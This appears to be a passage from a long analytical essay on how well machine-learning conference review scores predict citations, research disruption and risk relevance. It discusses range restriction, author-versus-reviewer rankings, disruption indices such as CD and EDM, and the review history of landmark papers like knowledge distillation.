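Larger samples suggest a small positive correlation among accepted papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared average scores with citations per month, again on a logarithmic scale, for accepted papers with at least one citation. The correlation was 0.085 for NeurIPS 2021 and 2022 and 0.103 for 2023. Each year had more than 2,000 papers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At ICLR, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 between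 2018 and 2023. The 2014 result is compatible with a true value near 0.1.

### Impact and confidence ratings

In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers rated a paper's potential impact separately from its quality. They gave a paper 2 if it was different enough from typical submissions that it might have a major impact on part of the community, and 1 if it was incremental. NeurIPS told them that a paper could rate high on one and low on the other, for example if it had a flaw but might open a new line of research. Among accepted papers, the impact rating had a correlation of 0.16 with citation impact, about three times the correlation for quality.

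The impact ratings of two committees correlated at just 0.27, and such low reliability limits how well they could predict citations. Dividing by the square root of the reliability estimates what the average rating of a very large panel would achieve:

0.16 / √0.27 ≈ 0.31

This estimate is rough. The 0.27 has a standard error of 0.075, which alone means the corrected correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.46. The 0.27 also comes from accepted and rejected papers together, while the 0.16 comes from accepted papers only. Still, the same correction raises the quality score's correlation only from 0.05 to 0.07, so reviewers as a group seem to have known something about future impact that their quality scores left out. A conference would struggle to use that knowledge, because doubling the number of reviewers per paper would raise the correlation only from 0.16 to about 0.20.

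Reviewers' average confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citation impact, with a correlation of 0.25. NeurIPS never intended confidence as a judgment of the paper, and it should depend on the reviewer's expertise. But when two separate committees reviewed the same papers, their average confidence correlated at 0.39, so something about the paper must affect it. Cortes and Lawrence suspect clarity, since a well-written paper is easier to judge and to build on.

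The popularity of a topic could produce the same pattern. A paper on a crowded topic is more likely to reach reviewers who know the literature, and there are more people who might cite it. If that is the reason, a paper about a danger few people have studied would get low confidence ratings and few citations however important it was. Hoepner and colleagues found that confidence was the only part of the review without a positive correlation with the overall score, so high confidence does not seem to help a paper much.

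### How selection weakens a correlation

The idea that reviewers can spot weak papers but not strong ones rests on the difference between correlations of 0.22 and 0.05. Part of that difference would appear even if reviewers were equally good at judging weak and strong papers, because of range restriction. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and when scores differ little, other influences account for more of the variation in citations.

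To see how large the effect is, let scores and citation impact follow bell curves and correlate at 0.30 across all submissions, and let the conference accept the top quarter by score. Scores among the accepted papers then have a standard deviation 0.49 times as large as among all submissions. For the rejected papers the ratio is 0.73. If ρ is the correlation among all submissions and *u* is this ratio, the correlation within the selected group is

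ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²).

| | Example | NeurIPS 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 0.30 | not available |
| Rejected papers | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Accepted papers | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the example, an extra point of score goes with the same expected gain in citation impact everywhere on the scale, yet the correlation is lower among accepted papers. Range restriction therefore explains about two fifths of the gap that Cortes and Lawrence found. Sampling error alone would produce a difference at least as large as the remaining one, between 0.15 and 0.05, about one time in thirteen. Real committees also do not accept strictly by score, so the restriction is milder than in the example.

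The 2014 data only hint that review scores predict citations less well among top papers. The later NeurIPS correlations of about 0.09 strengthen the case, because they are also below 0.15 and come from much larger samples. But the correlation may be weak because reviewers value something other than what attracts citations, not because they made mistakes. *The Publication Choice Problem* (2025) notes that NeurIPS often prefers theory and methods papers for its spotlights, and that these tend to get fewer citations than applied research.

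Top scores are also unstable. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40% of the papers in the top 5% by score at ICLR 2024 and 2025 fell out of that group after their authors replied to the reviews.

With a correlation of 0.30, the conference in the example would still reject about 45% of the most-cited 1% of submissions, compared with 75% if it chose at random. We should therefore expect some heavily cited rejects even if the review process works somewhat, and a list of them cannot show that the process is useless.

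A wider range of scores raises the correlation, just as a restricted range lowers it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found a rank correlation (which compares only the order of the papers) of 0.57 between reviewers' scores and citations at ICLR 2025, far above the other estimates. In their sample, the correlation was 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones.

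They deliberately drew about the same number of papers from most score levels, so very good and very bad papers were much more common in their sample than in the full pool of submissions. Their reliability figures imply that scores varied nearly twice as much in the sample as in the full pool. If that also holds for the 126 papers with usable citation data, the formula reduces 0.57 to about 0.35, close to the example. Those 126 papers were also unusual in having at least one citation and a formal identifier from a publisher or repository.

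### Missing papers and the effect of acceptance

Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Some authors presumably abandoned their papers, and others changed the title too much for the search to work. If the abandoned papers were mostly low-scoring, counting them as having zero citations would raise the correlation above 0.22. This is plausible because Arbuzov and colleagues found that at ICLR in 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers and only 0.5% of the highest-scoring tenth.

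Retitled papers could have the opposite effect if their ideas were good but the papers needed rewriting. Even for the papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, the citations went to a later version, which may have been better than the one the reviewers scored.

A bigger problem is that acceptance itself may bring citations. People come across a paper at the conference and trust it more because it passed review. If so, scores would appear to predict citations across all submissions even if reviewers could not tell good papers from bad.

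In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) ranked all ICLR 2020 submissions by average score and by citations per day since each paper first appeared online, and found a correlation of 0.46 between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.17 among posters alone and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. For the 107 spotlights and 48 orals it was about zero, though with so few papers the study could have missed a modest positive correlation.

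Tran and colleagues concluded that most of the 0.46 correlation came from the exposure that accepted papers get, but they did not allow for range restriction. If the conference accepted the top quarter by score, restriction alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. That would explain most of the drop for posters and nearly half the drop for rejected papers. Exposure may well explain the rest, but that is a smaller share than they thought.

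The study also counted citations very early. Its workshop version, *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), dates the collection to July 2020, less than a year after the ICLR 2020 papers were submitted. The study found that the overall correlation fell from 0.58 for 2017 to 0.47 for 2020, and took this as a sign that review was getting worse. But the 2017 papers had had three more years to collect citations, so the difference in age could explain the decline.

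*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes that, across the whole field, properly measuring the effect of acceptance on citations would require a trial in which a conference accepted some papers at random. The duplicate-committee experiments at NeurIPS cannot replace such a trial, because NeurIPS accepted nearly all of the papers on which the committees disagreed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the venue affects citations. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that papers at general machine learning conferences got about 75% more citations than the most similar papers from the same year at language processing conferences. The comparison matched papers on content but not on quality, so the audience probably accounts for only part of the difference.

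Peer review has predicted citations better in economics than in machine learning. *What Do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2020) followed submissions to four leading economics journals, including those the editors rejected. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations in an analysis that allowed for a direct effect of publication. The weak results in machine learning may therefore be due more to how its conferences are run than to a general inability of experts to foresee influence.

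### Authors against reviewers at ICML 2023

Reviewers can also be compared with authors, who know their papers better. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors at ICML 2023 to rank their own submissions by quality. They asked right after the submission deadline, before anyone had seen a review. Ranking kept authors from calling all their papers excellent.

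Of the 18,535 authors, 1,342 ranked two or more papers, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. Su and colleagues counted the citations each paper received in the 16 months from July 2023. They kept only papers whose title and author list exactly matched a record on Semantic Scholar, which left 1,527. Half of these had at least 4 citations, and the average was 14.7.

For each author with several accepted papers, they compared citations for the papers the author ranked highest and lowest, then for the papers reviewers scored highest and lowest. They did the same for rejected papers. The table gives the average number of citations.

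| Papers sorted by | Accepted, top | Accepted, bottom | Rejected, top | Rejected, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Score before authors' replies | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

The papers that authors ranked first got about twice as many citations as those they ranked last. The differences in citations by review score were smaller, and none was statistically significant. Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do.

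Among accepted papers, though, much of the advantage of authors' rankings over review scores comes from a single paper, the most-cited submission, with 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but its final review score was 5, lower than their other submissions received, and ICML accepted it only as a poster. The comparison includes 280 authors, so this paper adds at least 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it falls into. Without it, the gap between top and bottom papers would be about 10 citations when sorting by authors' rankings and about 11 when sorting by final scores. The 75th percentiles are identical under the two methods, at 21 citations for the top papers and 15 for the bottom ones.

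This is a reason to doubt that authors are generally better judges of accepted papers. But it shouldn't reassure someone looking for the most important results, because the one paper that reviewers ranked too low was the most cited.

The authors' advantage among rejected papers is more convincing, because no paper there had more than 253 citations. Reviewers' scores were almost useless for predicting which of an author's rejected papers would be cited more, which seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.22 in the 2014 data. This may be because comparing papers by the same author removes differences between authors. Some of the 0.22 correlation may arise because experienced authors' papers both score better and get more citations.

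Authors can also help their predictions come true by giving more talks about a favorite paper or continuing the project. Su and colleagues found that the results held after they adjusted for self-citations and for how early a preprint appeared, but neither adjustment accounts for how hard the authors promoted the paper.

Of the 22 papers in the sample that received more than 150 citations, ICML accepted 15, a detection rate of 68%. The plausible range is wide, from 47% to 84%, because there are so few papers. ICML accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so reviewers did much better than chance. But the 68% may overstate how well they did, since acceptance could have pushed some papers past 150 citations, and accepted papers may have been easier to match on Semantic Scholar.

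For 17 of the 22 papers, including 4 of the 7 that ICML rejected, at least one author had ranked the paper first among their own submissions. Fourteen had the highest final score among an author's submissions. The difference of three papers is too small to mean much. Chance could also explain some of the 17, because about half of the papers by authors with two submissions would come first even if the rankings were random.

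### Papers that conferences rejected and researchers cited

In *ReviewGuard*, a larger study of rejected papers, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 10,253 papers that ICLR, NeurIPS and a smaller medical imaging conference had rejected between 2018 and 2025. They found that 2,365 had later come out elsewhere, and divided the 1,000 most cited of these, as of December 2025, into ten groups of 100.

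The most-cited group averaged 214 citations per paper, and the least-cited group averaged 6. The original reviewers had given the two groups almost the same average ratings, 5.32 and 5.06 on a scale from 1 to 10. The sixth group had the lowest average rating, 4.69.

Yet Rasool and colleagues also give a rank correlation of 0.49 between human ratings and citations for the same 1,000 papers, which would be among the highest in these studies. This is very hard to reconcile with the group averages, which rise by less than 0.02 points per group as citations increase. If individual papers' ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, that slope corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. The order of papers within each group could add at most 0.10, because it accounts for only 1% of the variation in citation rank. The total correlation should therefore be no more than about 0.15.

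Even the ten averages, which remove the variation between individual papers, correlate with the order of the groups at only 0.28. At least one of the two published figures must be wrong or measure something other than its description suggests. Neither is strong evidence about reviewers until someone recomputes them from the data.

Rasool and colleagues chose the 1,000 papers by later citations, which nobody could have known at the time of review. Leaving out less-cited papers narrows the range of citations, which normally weakens a correlation. For a random fifth of the 2,365 papers, they report a correlation of 0.51 between human scores and citations. If that held for the whole group, keeping only the 1,000 most cited should have reduced it to about 0.32, but they report 0.49.

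The language model they trained to predict citations has a correlation of 0.61 for all 2,365 papers, but 0.78 for the top 1,000. They attribute the difference to noise among rarely cited papers, where one or two citations can change a paper's rank. That could be part of the reason, but a conference has to find the important papers among all its submissions, including the thousands that nobody will cite, and the headline figure of 0.78 doesn't measure how well the model would do that.

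Every paper in the sample was also rejected, and conferences seldom reject papers with high ratings. This makes one of the study's more striking results almost automatic: of the 211 papers with at least 29 citations, only 1.4% had an average rating of 7 or more. Reviewers may have undervalued these papers, but if reviewers had given them a 7, the conference would probably have accepted most of them, and they would not be in the sample.

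*ReviewGuard* does establish that conferences regularly reject papers that go on to collect hundreds of citations. Its sample has no accepted papers, so it can't show what share of all influential papers are rejected. The ICML study, in which 7 of 22 highly cited papers were rejected, is small but a better guide to that share.

### Why citations are a poor stand-in for risk relevance

Researchers cite a paper when they use its data, compare their method with it or need a reference for background. None of these reasons depends on whether the paper's findings should change an estimate of AI risk. In the *ReviewGuard* data, a rejected paper that introduced MMBench, a test for models that work with images and text, has 1,618 citations. Researchers who report a score on a test normally cite its source, so a popular test collects citations even if no result on it is surprising.

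Cortes and Lawrence point out that citation counts miss adoption by industry, use in public policy and effects on public awareness. Those are the main ways a risk-relevant result would make a difference. For example, a company might read that its safeguard fails and quietly replace it without ever citing the paper.

Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. Hoepner and colleagues say that differences in popularity between fields probably distorted their results. When they split ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between scores and citations became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. A finding about a danger that fifty people study cannot get citations as fast as a small improvement to a method that thousands use. A convincing negative result may also get fewer citations because it persuades people to leave the topic.

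Citations also depend on who wrote the paper. Rasool and colleagues built a simple predictor from authors' earlier citation records, and it correlated with later citations at 0.42. Adding the year, venue, topic, title and abstract raised the correlation to 0.53, still without any assessment of whether the paper was correct. In economics, Card and DellaVigna reported in a 2017 working paper that papers by highly published authors got more citations than others with the same referee ratings. Specialists they surveyed did not think these authors got too many citations, so reputation may partly reflect real quality. But a newcomer with an alarming result would still be at a disadvantage.

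Citations are also a poor way to find large-scale experiments, which can show what the next generation of AI systems will be able to do. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 5,583 papers on language processing. A tenfold increase in reported computing hardware was associated with about 58% more expected citations, but papers with high-end hardware made up less than a third of the highly cited ones.

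Citation counts also take years to settle, but someone watching for danger needs to recognize a result within weeks. Studies with short citation windows, such as the 16 months at ICML, favor work that others can use immediately. A citation counts the same whether the later paper builds on a result or refutes it, so a reassuring claim about a safeguard could become highly cited because many groups showed it was false.

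A modest correlation between scores and citations puts almost no limit on the correlation between scores and risk relevance. If scores correlate with citation impact at 0.3, and citation impact correlates with risk relevance at 0.3, the correlation between scores and risk relevance could mathematically be anything from −0.82 to 1. It would be 0.09 if citation impact fully accounted for the relationship between scores and risk relevance.

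## Whether reviewers notice papers that change a field's direction

A paper that leads researchers to drop one method for another can get fewer citations than one that doesn't change what anyone works on. A convincing demonstration that a trusted safeguard fails should make researchers change what they do, so how much a paper redirects research is a closer proxy for its importance to AI risk than its citation count.

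### Disruption measures

The usual disruption measure is the CD index (for consolidation and destabilization), which Funk and Owen-Smith developed for patents. It assumes that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the paper without citing what it built on. Let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. Nⱼ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, give the index as

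CD = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose paper F cites two older papers, A and B, and ten later papers cite at least one of the three.

| What the later papers cite | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| F, but neither A nor B | Nᵢ = 6 |
| F and at least one of A and B | Nⱼ = 2 |
| A or B, but not F | Nₖ = 2 |

The index for F is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Even with 1,000 citations, F would have an index of 0 if half of the citing papers also cited A or B.

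Expert opinion gives the index some support. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) describes a survey in which scholars named papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields. The disruptive papers had an average index of 0.21, which would rank in the top 1% of all papers, and the consolidating ones averaged −0.011.

But a single citation can reverse a score. Suppose two groups report the same discovery at the same time, and twelve later papers cite both reports and nothing older. Each report scores 1. If one report also cites the other, its score falls to −1, because all twelve later papers cite it together with one of its references. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) examined the ten landmark papers on which the CD index and their own measure differed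 most, and found that all ten involved related or simultaneous discoveries. Missing data can also raise scores. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) notes that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1.

Zhou and colleagues tested the CD index and seven variants on 10.7 million papers, a few hundred of which had won honors such as a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. On average across five kinds of honor, a random honored paper had a higher CD index than a random other paper only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Citation counts ranked the honored paper higher 95% of the time. The best variant reached 88%, but combining it with citation counts was barely better than using citation counts alone. This test favors citation counts because prizes go to famous papers, but the CD index still did poorly.

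Kim and colleagues' alternative uses more of the citation network. A program starts at a paper, moves to one of its references, then to one of that paper's references, and so on, many times over. From these walks it learns two vectors (lists of numbers) for each paper. The past vector **p** represents the work the paper builds on, and the future vector **f** represents the work that builds on it. Training adjusts the vectors so that they predict which older papers *j* appear soon after paper *i* on a walk:

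Pr(*j* | *i*) = exp(**f**ⱼ · **p**ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(**f**ₖ · **p**ᵢ).

If later authors keep drawing on the same older work as the paper did, its two vectors point in similar directions. If they leave that work behind, the vectors move apart. The embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM) is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

EDM = 1 − (**f** · **p**) / (|**f**| |**p**|).

An EDM of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and an EDM of 1 means they are at right angles. Kim and colleagues tested the measure on 302 Nobel Prize papers in a database of more than 55 million. With citation counts held fixed, moving up ten percentiles in EDM raised the odds that a paper was a Nobel paper by 34%, while the CD index had no clear effect. Citation counts were again by far the strongest predictor.

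### Review scores and disruption at ICLR

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied EDM to ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. The study started with 36,113 submissions, the same number and years as in *The Review Lottery*. Huang found 27,843 of them on Semantic Scholar, built a network from the citations between ICLR submissions, and calculated an EDM for 22,302. The average EDM was 0.76, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees.

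EDM had a rank correlation of −0.003 with a paper's average review score and −0.005 with the variance of its scores. With 22,302 papers, the standard error is about 0.007, so a true correlation of even 0.02 is unlikely. (A caption in the study gives the sample as the 8,586 accepted papers, but the p-values fit the larger number.) Accepted papers had an average EDM of 0.760 and the others 0.762, a difference of about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

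The papers that Huang calls rejected are all the submissions that ICLR did not accept, including the many that their authors withdrew. The comparison therefore reflects authors' decisions as well as committees'.

The comparison also leaves out papers without an EDM, which were more often papers that ICLR had not accepted. Counting every submission changes the result slightly.

| | Submissions | With an EDM | In the top tenth by EDM | Top tenth as a share of submissions |
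|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,213 | 8,586 | about 816 | 7.3% |
| Not accepted | 24,900 | 13,716 | about 1,413 | 5.7% |

By this count, ICLR accepted 37% of the papers with the highest EDM, compared with 31% of all submissions. If EDM accurately measured how much a paper changes its field's direction, reviewers would be recognizing such papers only slightly better than chance. Even that small difference could come from the exposure that acceptance brings.

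### Problems with the ICLR network

A paper's future vector depends only on the papers that cite it, directly or through a chain of citations. Only 12,831 papers in Huang's network are cited by another ICLR submission. At least 9,471 of the 22,302 papers with an EDM are therefore uncited in the network, and their scores cannot reflect how they changed later work. Many had no time to be cited, because submissions from 2025 make up almost a third of the data and the network ends that year.

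The rankings are also unstable. When Huang generated fewer walks, and did so in parallel rather than one after another, the new rankings had correlations between −0.10 and −0.18 with the original one. Three runs that differed only in their random starting values had correlations of about 0.55 with each other. Huang argues that conclusions about whole distributions still hold, but a correlation with review scores depends on where individual papers rank. A ranking this unstable could easily be uncorrelated with review scores even if reviewers' opinions were informative.

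EDM carries some information, since it identifies highly cited papers. A random paper from the most-cited 2% had a higher EDM than a random other paper 83% of the time. But EDM is meant to capture something other than citations, so this is odd evidence for it, and the result came from the same citation network. Huang also had a language model label 50 papers as disruptive or not from their titles and abstracts. EDM matched those labels no better than guessing, though only nine papers were labeled disruptive and the model often gave different labels on a second run.

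The network has no citations from outside ICLR, so a paper could redirect work elsewhere without any change in its EDM. The study found no evidence that reviewers can recognize changes of direction, but because of this gap it could have missed a modest ability to do so.

### Bridges between topics and "misaligned" papers

Huang also looked for types of paper that reviewers undervalue. The "review gap" is a paper's EDM percentile minus its review score percentile, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive gap means the paper ranked higher on disruption than on review scores.

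The 1,119 papers that Huang calls recognition-misaligned have the largest average gap, 0.59. To qualify, a paper needed an EDM in the top tenth and either a low average score or sharply divided reviewers. The gap therefore comes largely from how the papers were selected. If EDM and review scores were unrelated, papers in the top tenth by EDM would average the 95th percentile on EDM and the 50th on scores, a gap of 0.45 even without selecting for low scores.

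"Topic bridges" are papers in topics that exchange many citations with other topics, and papers in at least two topics built on them within two years. Their average gap was 0.145, compared with −0.103 for papers that fit none of Huang's types. About 410 bridges were also in the misaligned group. If those had that group's typical gap, the remaining bridges would average about 0.08, still well above −0.103.

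Huang concludes that reviewers systematically score bridges too low. But the gap between a paper's EDM and its review score can also come from a high EDM, and papers whose successors are spread over several topics may get a high EDM for that reason alone. The gap therefore does not show that bridges scored below average. Many risk-relevant results connect fields, such as machine learning and biosecurity, so a real penalty for such papers would be a serious weakness in peer review.

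Reviewers neither favored nor penalized "topic initiators" relative to ordinary papers. But Huang applies this label to every paper in a topic whose share of ICLR submissions at least doubled in the following years, so it includes that year's imitators as well as the originator. The finding that these topics grew 7.55 times as much as others is also partly a result of selecting topics that grew.

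### Fashionable and unfashionable topics

Huang then averaged the review gap by topic and described topics with negative gaps as overvalued.

| Topic | Average gap | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video generation | −0.265 | 123 |
| Vision transformers | −0.249 | 106 |
| State space models | −0.225 | 51 |
| Diffusion image generation | −0.220 | 687 |
| Federated learning | +0.050 | 477 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | +0.090 | 59 |
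| Active learning | +0.093 | 66 |
| Quantum machine learning | +0.193 | 35 |

Diffusion models, which work by removing noise step by step, became a standard way to generate images. State space models gave researchers a serious alternative to the transformer for long sequences. If reviewers scored papers on these models highly, they were arguably recognizing a change in the field's direction.

The "overvalued" label probably results largely from a weakness that Huang acknowledges. EDM gives low scores to papers whose successors stay close to the same earlier work, which is common in fast-growing topics where researchers cite the same recent papers. A prize-winning paper that put diffusion models into a general mathematical framework scored at the 26th percentile, and another prize-winning diffusion paper scored at the 2nd.

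Safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems to pursue rewards without breaking safety constraints, is the topic in the table closest to AI risk. Its gap is too uncertain to show bias. With 59 papers, the standard error is about 0.05 if scores and EDM are unrelated, and chance alone would give a few of Huang's 113 topics gaps nearly twice that size.

There is better evidence that topic affects decisions. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They found that a paper's topic helped predict acceptance even after they accounted for its score and year. Among 2026 papers with scores around 5.0, the median difference in acceptance rate between pairs of topics was 6 percentage points.

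Xu and colleagues also compared ten emerging topics, such as test-time scaling (giving a model more computation when it answers), with ten established ones that were shrinking or growing slowly. In 2025 ICLR accepted 40.5% of papers on the emerging topics and 27.5% on the established ones. In 2026 the rates were 32.5% and 24.6%, although the median scores were almost the same.

This is evidence against the idea that reviewers resist new directions in general. But Xu and colleagues chose the emerging topics for their growth through 2026, and each already had at least 30 ICLR papers in 2025, so reviewers could see that the field was moving toward them. These acceptance rates don't measure how reviewers treat the first paper on a neglected danger, when few others are working on it.

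### Whether review selects for something else

Huang suggests that conferences select for rigor, immediate contribution and fit, which are partly unrelated to whether a paper redirects later research. Huang does not conclude that peer review has failed. Huang's explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure rigor or fit, so it cannot rule out that the disruption measure is noisy or that nobody could have predicted which papers would redirect research.

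In other ICLR data, Kargaran and colleagues found that overall ratings followed reviewers' ratings of a paper's contribution more closely than their ratings of its soundness. Reviewers seem to reward what they regard as a contribution more than rigor, so what they count as new matters.

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers from those on which the reviewers largely agreed. Predicting that the high-rated papers were accepted and the low-rated ones rejected was correct for 93.5% of the technical sample and 97.0% of the empirical sample.

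Liu and Zhai conclude that the novelty ratings are hard to separate from overall quality. Choosing extreme cases exaggerates the overlap, and some of the decisions may have been based on novelty. Even so, someone could not rely on these ratings to find papers that are new and important but roughly executed.

Reviewers may also confuse novelty with being up to date. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that ICLR papers with more references from the previous two years got higher ratings for empirical novelty, and papers with many older references got lower ones. This could disadvantage an author who revives a neglected question about AI risk and so has little recent work to cite.

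### Novel work in other sciences

Studies of journals disagree about whether peer review penalizes novelty. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to difficult combinations. Among 1,056,936 articles from 2001, the novel ones tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (fewer citations per paper) than expected. Wang and colleagues warn that short-term citation counts can undervalue such work. Their data include only published papers, so it is unclear whether leading journals rejected the novel ones or never received them.

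Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, as Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* recounts. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts were published elsewhere. The accepted papers got more citations on average, but the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

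This result could be due to chance, because the journals had accepted only 62 of the 819 published papers. If they had chosen at random, the 14 most cited papers would all have been rejects about a third of the time. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) concludes that methods that raise average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work, but citation counts don't show whether those 14 papers were unconventional. The result also carries over poorly to machine learning conferences, because 12 of the 14 were rejected before reaching reviewers, and these conferences send most submissions to review.

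A later and larger study found that journals were more likely to accept novel manuscripts. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual its rarest combinations of cited journals were. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

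Novel papers did best when they were otherwise conventional. Papers whose typical combinations of references were the most conventional had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than those whose combinations were the least conventional. Papers that cited many different journals relative to the length of their reference lists did worse, which fits Huang's suspicion that reviewers undervalue work that connects fields.

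The analysis omits about half of the manuscripts rejected by *Cell*, one of the 49 journals, mostly because nobody could trace a published version. If novel papers were more likely to be missing, the study would overstate how much journals favor novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues had the original text of some *Cell* submissions, and novelty predicted acceptance among those too, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

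The preference for novelty came mainly from editors. Across the journals, reviewers' recommendations were only weakly related to novelty, but among papers with equally enthusiastic reviewers, editors' acceptance rate was 7.0 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the difference was 18.1 points. Area chairs at conferences can also overrule reviewers, but there is no evidence that they use this power to favor novel work as *Cell*'s editors do.

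Unlike this study, studies of grant competitions have often found that reviewers prefer safe projects. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom that could explain the difference. In the model, reviewers initially doubt surprising ideas, and a grant applicant has no results to change their minds, while a researcher submitting a finished paper does. If the model holds for machine learning, reviewers should be more receptive to a working demonstration that a safeguard fails than to an argument that future systems will be dangerous.

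## How landmark papers fared in review

For some papers that later changed what AI systems can do, the reviews are public or the authors have described them. Unlike averages over thousands of papers, these cases can show what went wrong in a particular review, but not how often such errors happen.

The table gives the earliest known decision on ten landmark papers. Word2vec, a method for turning words into vectors, appears twice because ICLR rejected the first paper on it and NeurIPS later honored the second.

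| Outcome | Paper | Decision | What it changed for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | word2vec, first paper | ICLR 2013, workshop poster only | Programs could learn how words relate from unlabeled text, an early step toward language models |
| Rejected | Knowledge distillation | NeurIPS 2014, workshop only | Small, cheap models could take over much of a large model's ability |
| Rejected | RoBERTa | ICLR 2020 | An existing design had unused ability that better training brought out |
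| Rejected | Mamba | ICLR 2024 | Long inputs became cheaper to process |
| Accepted without distinction | Transformer | NeurIPS 2017, poster | Training could run in parallel, which made far larger models practical |
| Accepted without distinction | Reinforcement learning from human preferences | NeurIPS 2017, poster | People could train a system toward goals they cannot write as a formula |
| Accepted without distinction | Chain-of-thought prompting | NeurIPS 2022, no prize | Models solved harder problems by writing out steps, which people can try to monitor |
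| Accepted without distinction | InstructGPT | NeurIPS 2022, no prize | Preference training made language models follow instructions |
| Accepted with distinction | GPT-3 | NeurIPS 2020, oral and best paper | One model could do many tasks from a few examples, and did them better as it grew |
| Accepted with distinction | Chinchilla | NeurIPS 2022, outstanding paper | Developers could get more ability from the same amount of computation |
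| Honored years later | word2vec, second paper | NeurIPS 2013, Test of Time award in 2023 | As for the first paper |

### Knowledge distillation at NeurIPS 2014

A network that classifies pictures computes a number *z*ᵢ for each label *i* and turns these numbers into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The temperature *T* is normally 1. Suppose the network's scores *z* are 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and −2 for "car". The network then gives about 95% to dog, 5% to cat and 0.1% to car. At *T* = 4 the same scores give 61%, 29% and 11%, which makes it much easier to see that the picture looks more like a cat than a car. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to reproduce a large network's softened probabilities. The small network learns more from each picture this way than from the correct label alone.

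In the Latent Space interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Jeff Dean recalls that Google had a set of 300 million training images and got much better results by combining perhaps 50 specialized models. That was too many to run for every user, so he and his colleagues looked for a way to compress them into one.

NeurIPS rejected "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean presented it at a workshop there instead and posted a preprint in March 2015. According to Blockchain.News' *AI Model Distillation* (2025), Dean wrote in December 2025 that the reviewers had considered it "unlikely to have significant impact". This is one author's account, written eleven years after the rejection.

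*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, by Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana, describes training shallow networks to imitate deep ones on a speech test and an image test. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and three of the five reviews on its review page are enthusiastic. A fourth reviewer thought the data sets too small and gave the lowest score, 5 out of 10. According to Ba and Caruana's reply, this reviewer also thought the work technically sound but unlikely to have significant impact. The fifth reviewer, whose review arrived late, called the theoretical analysis "extremely weak" and noted that similar methods already existed.

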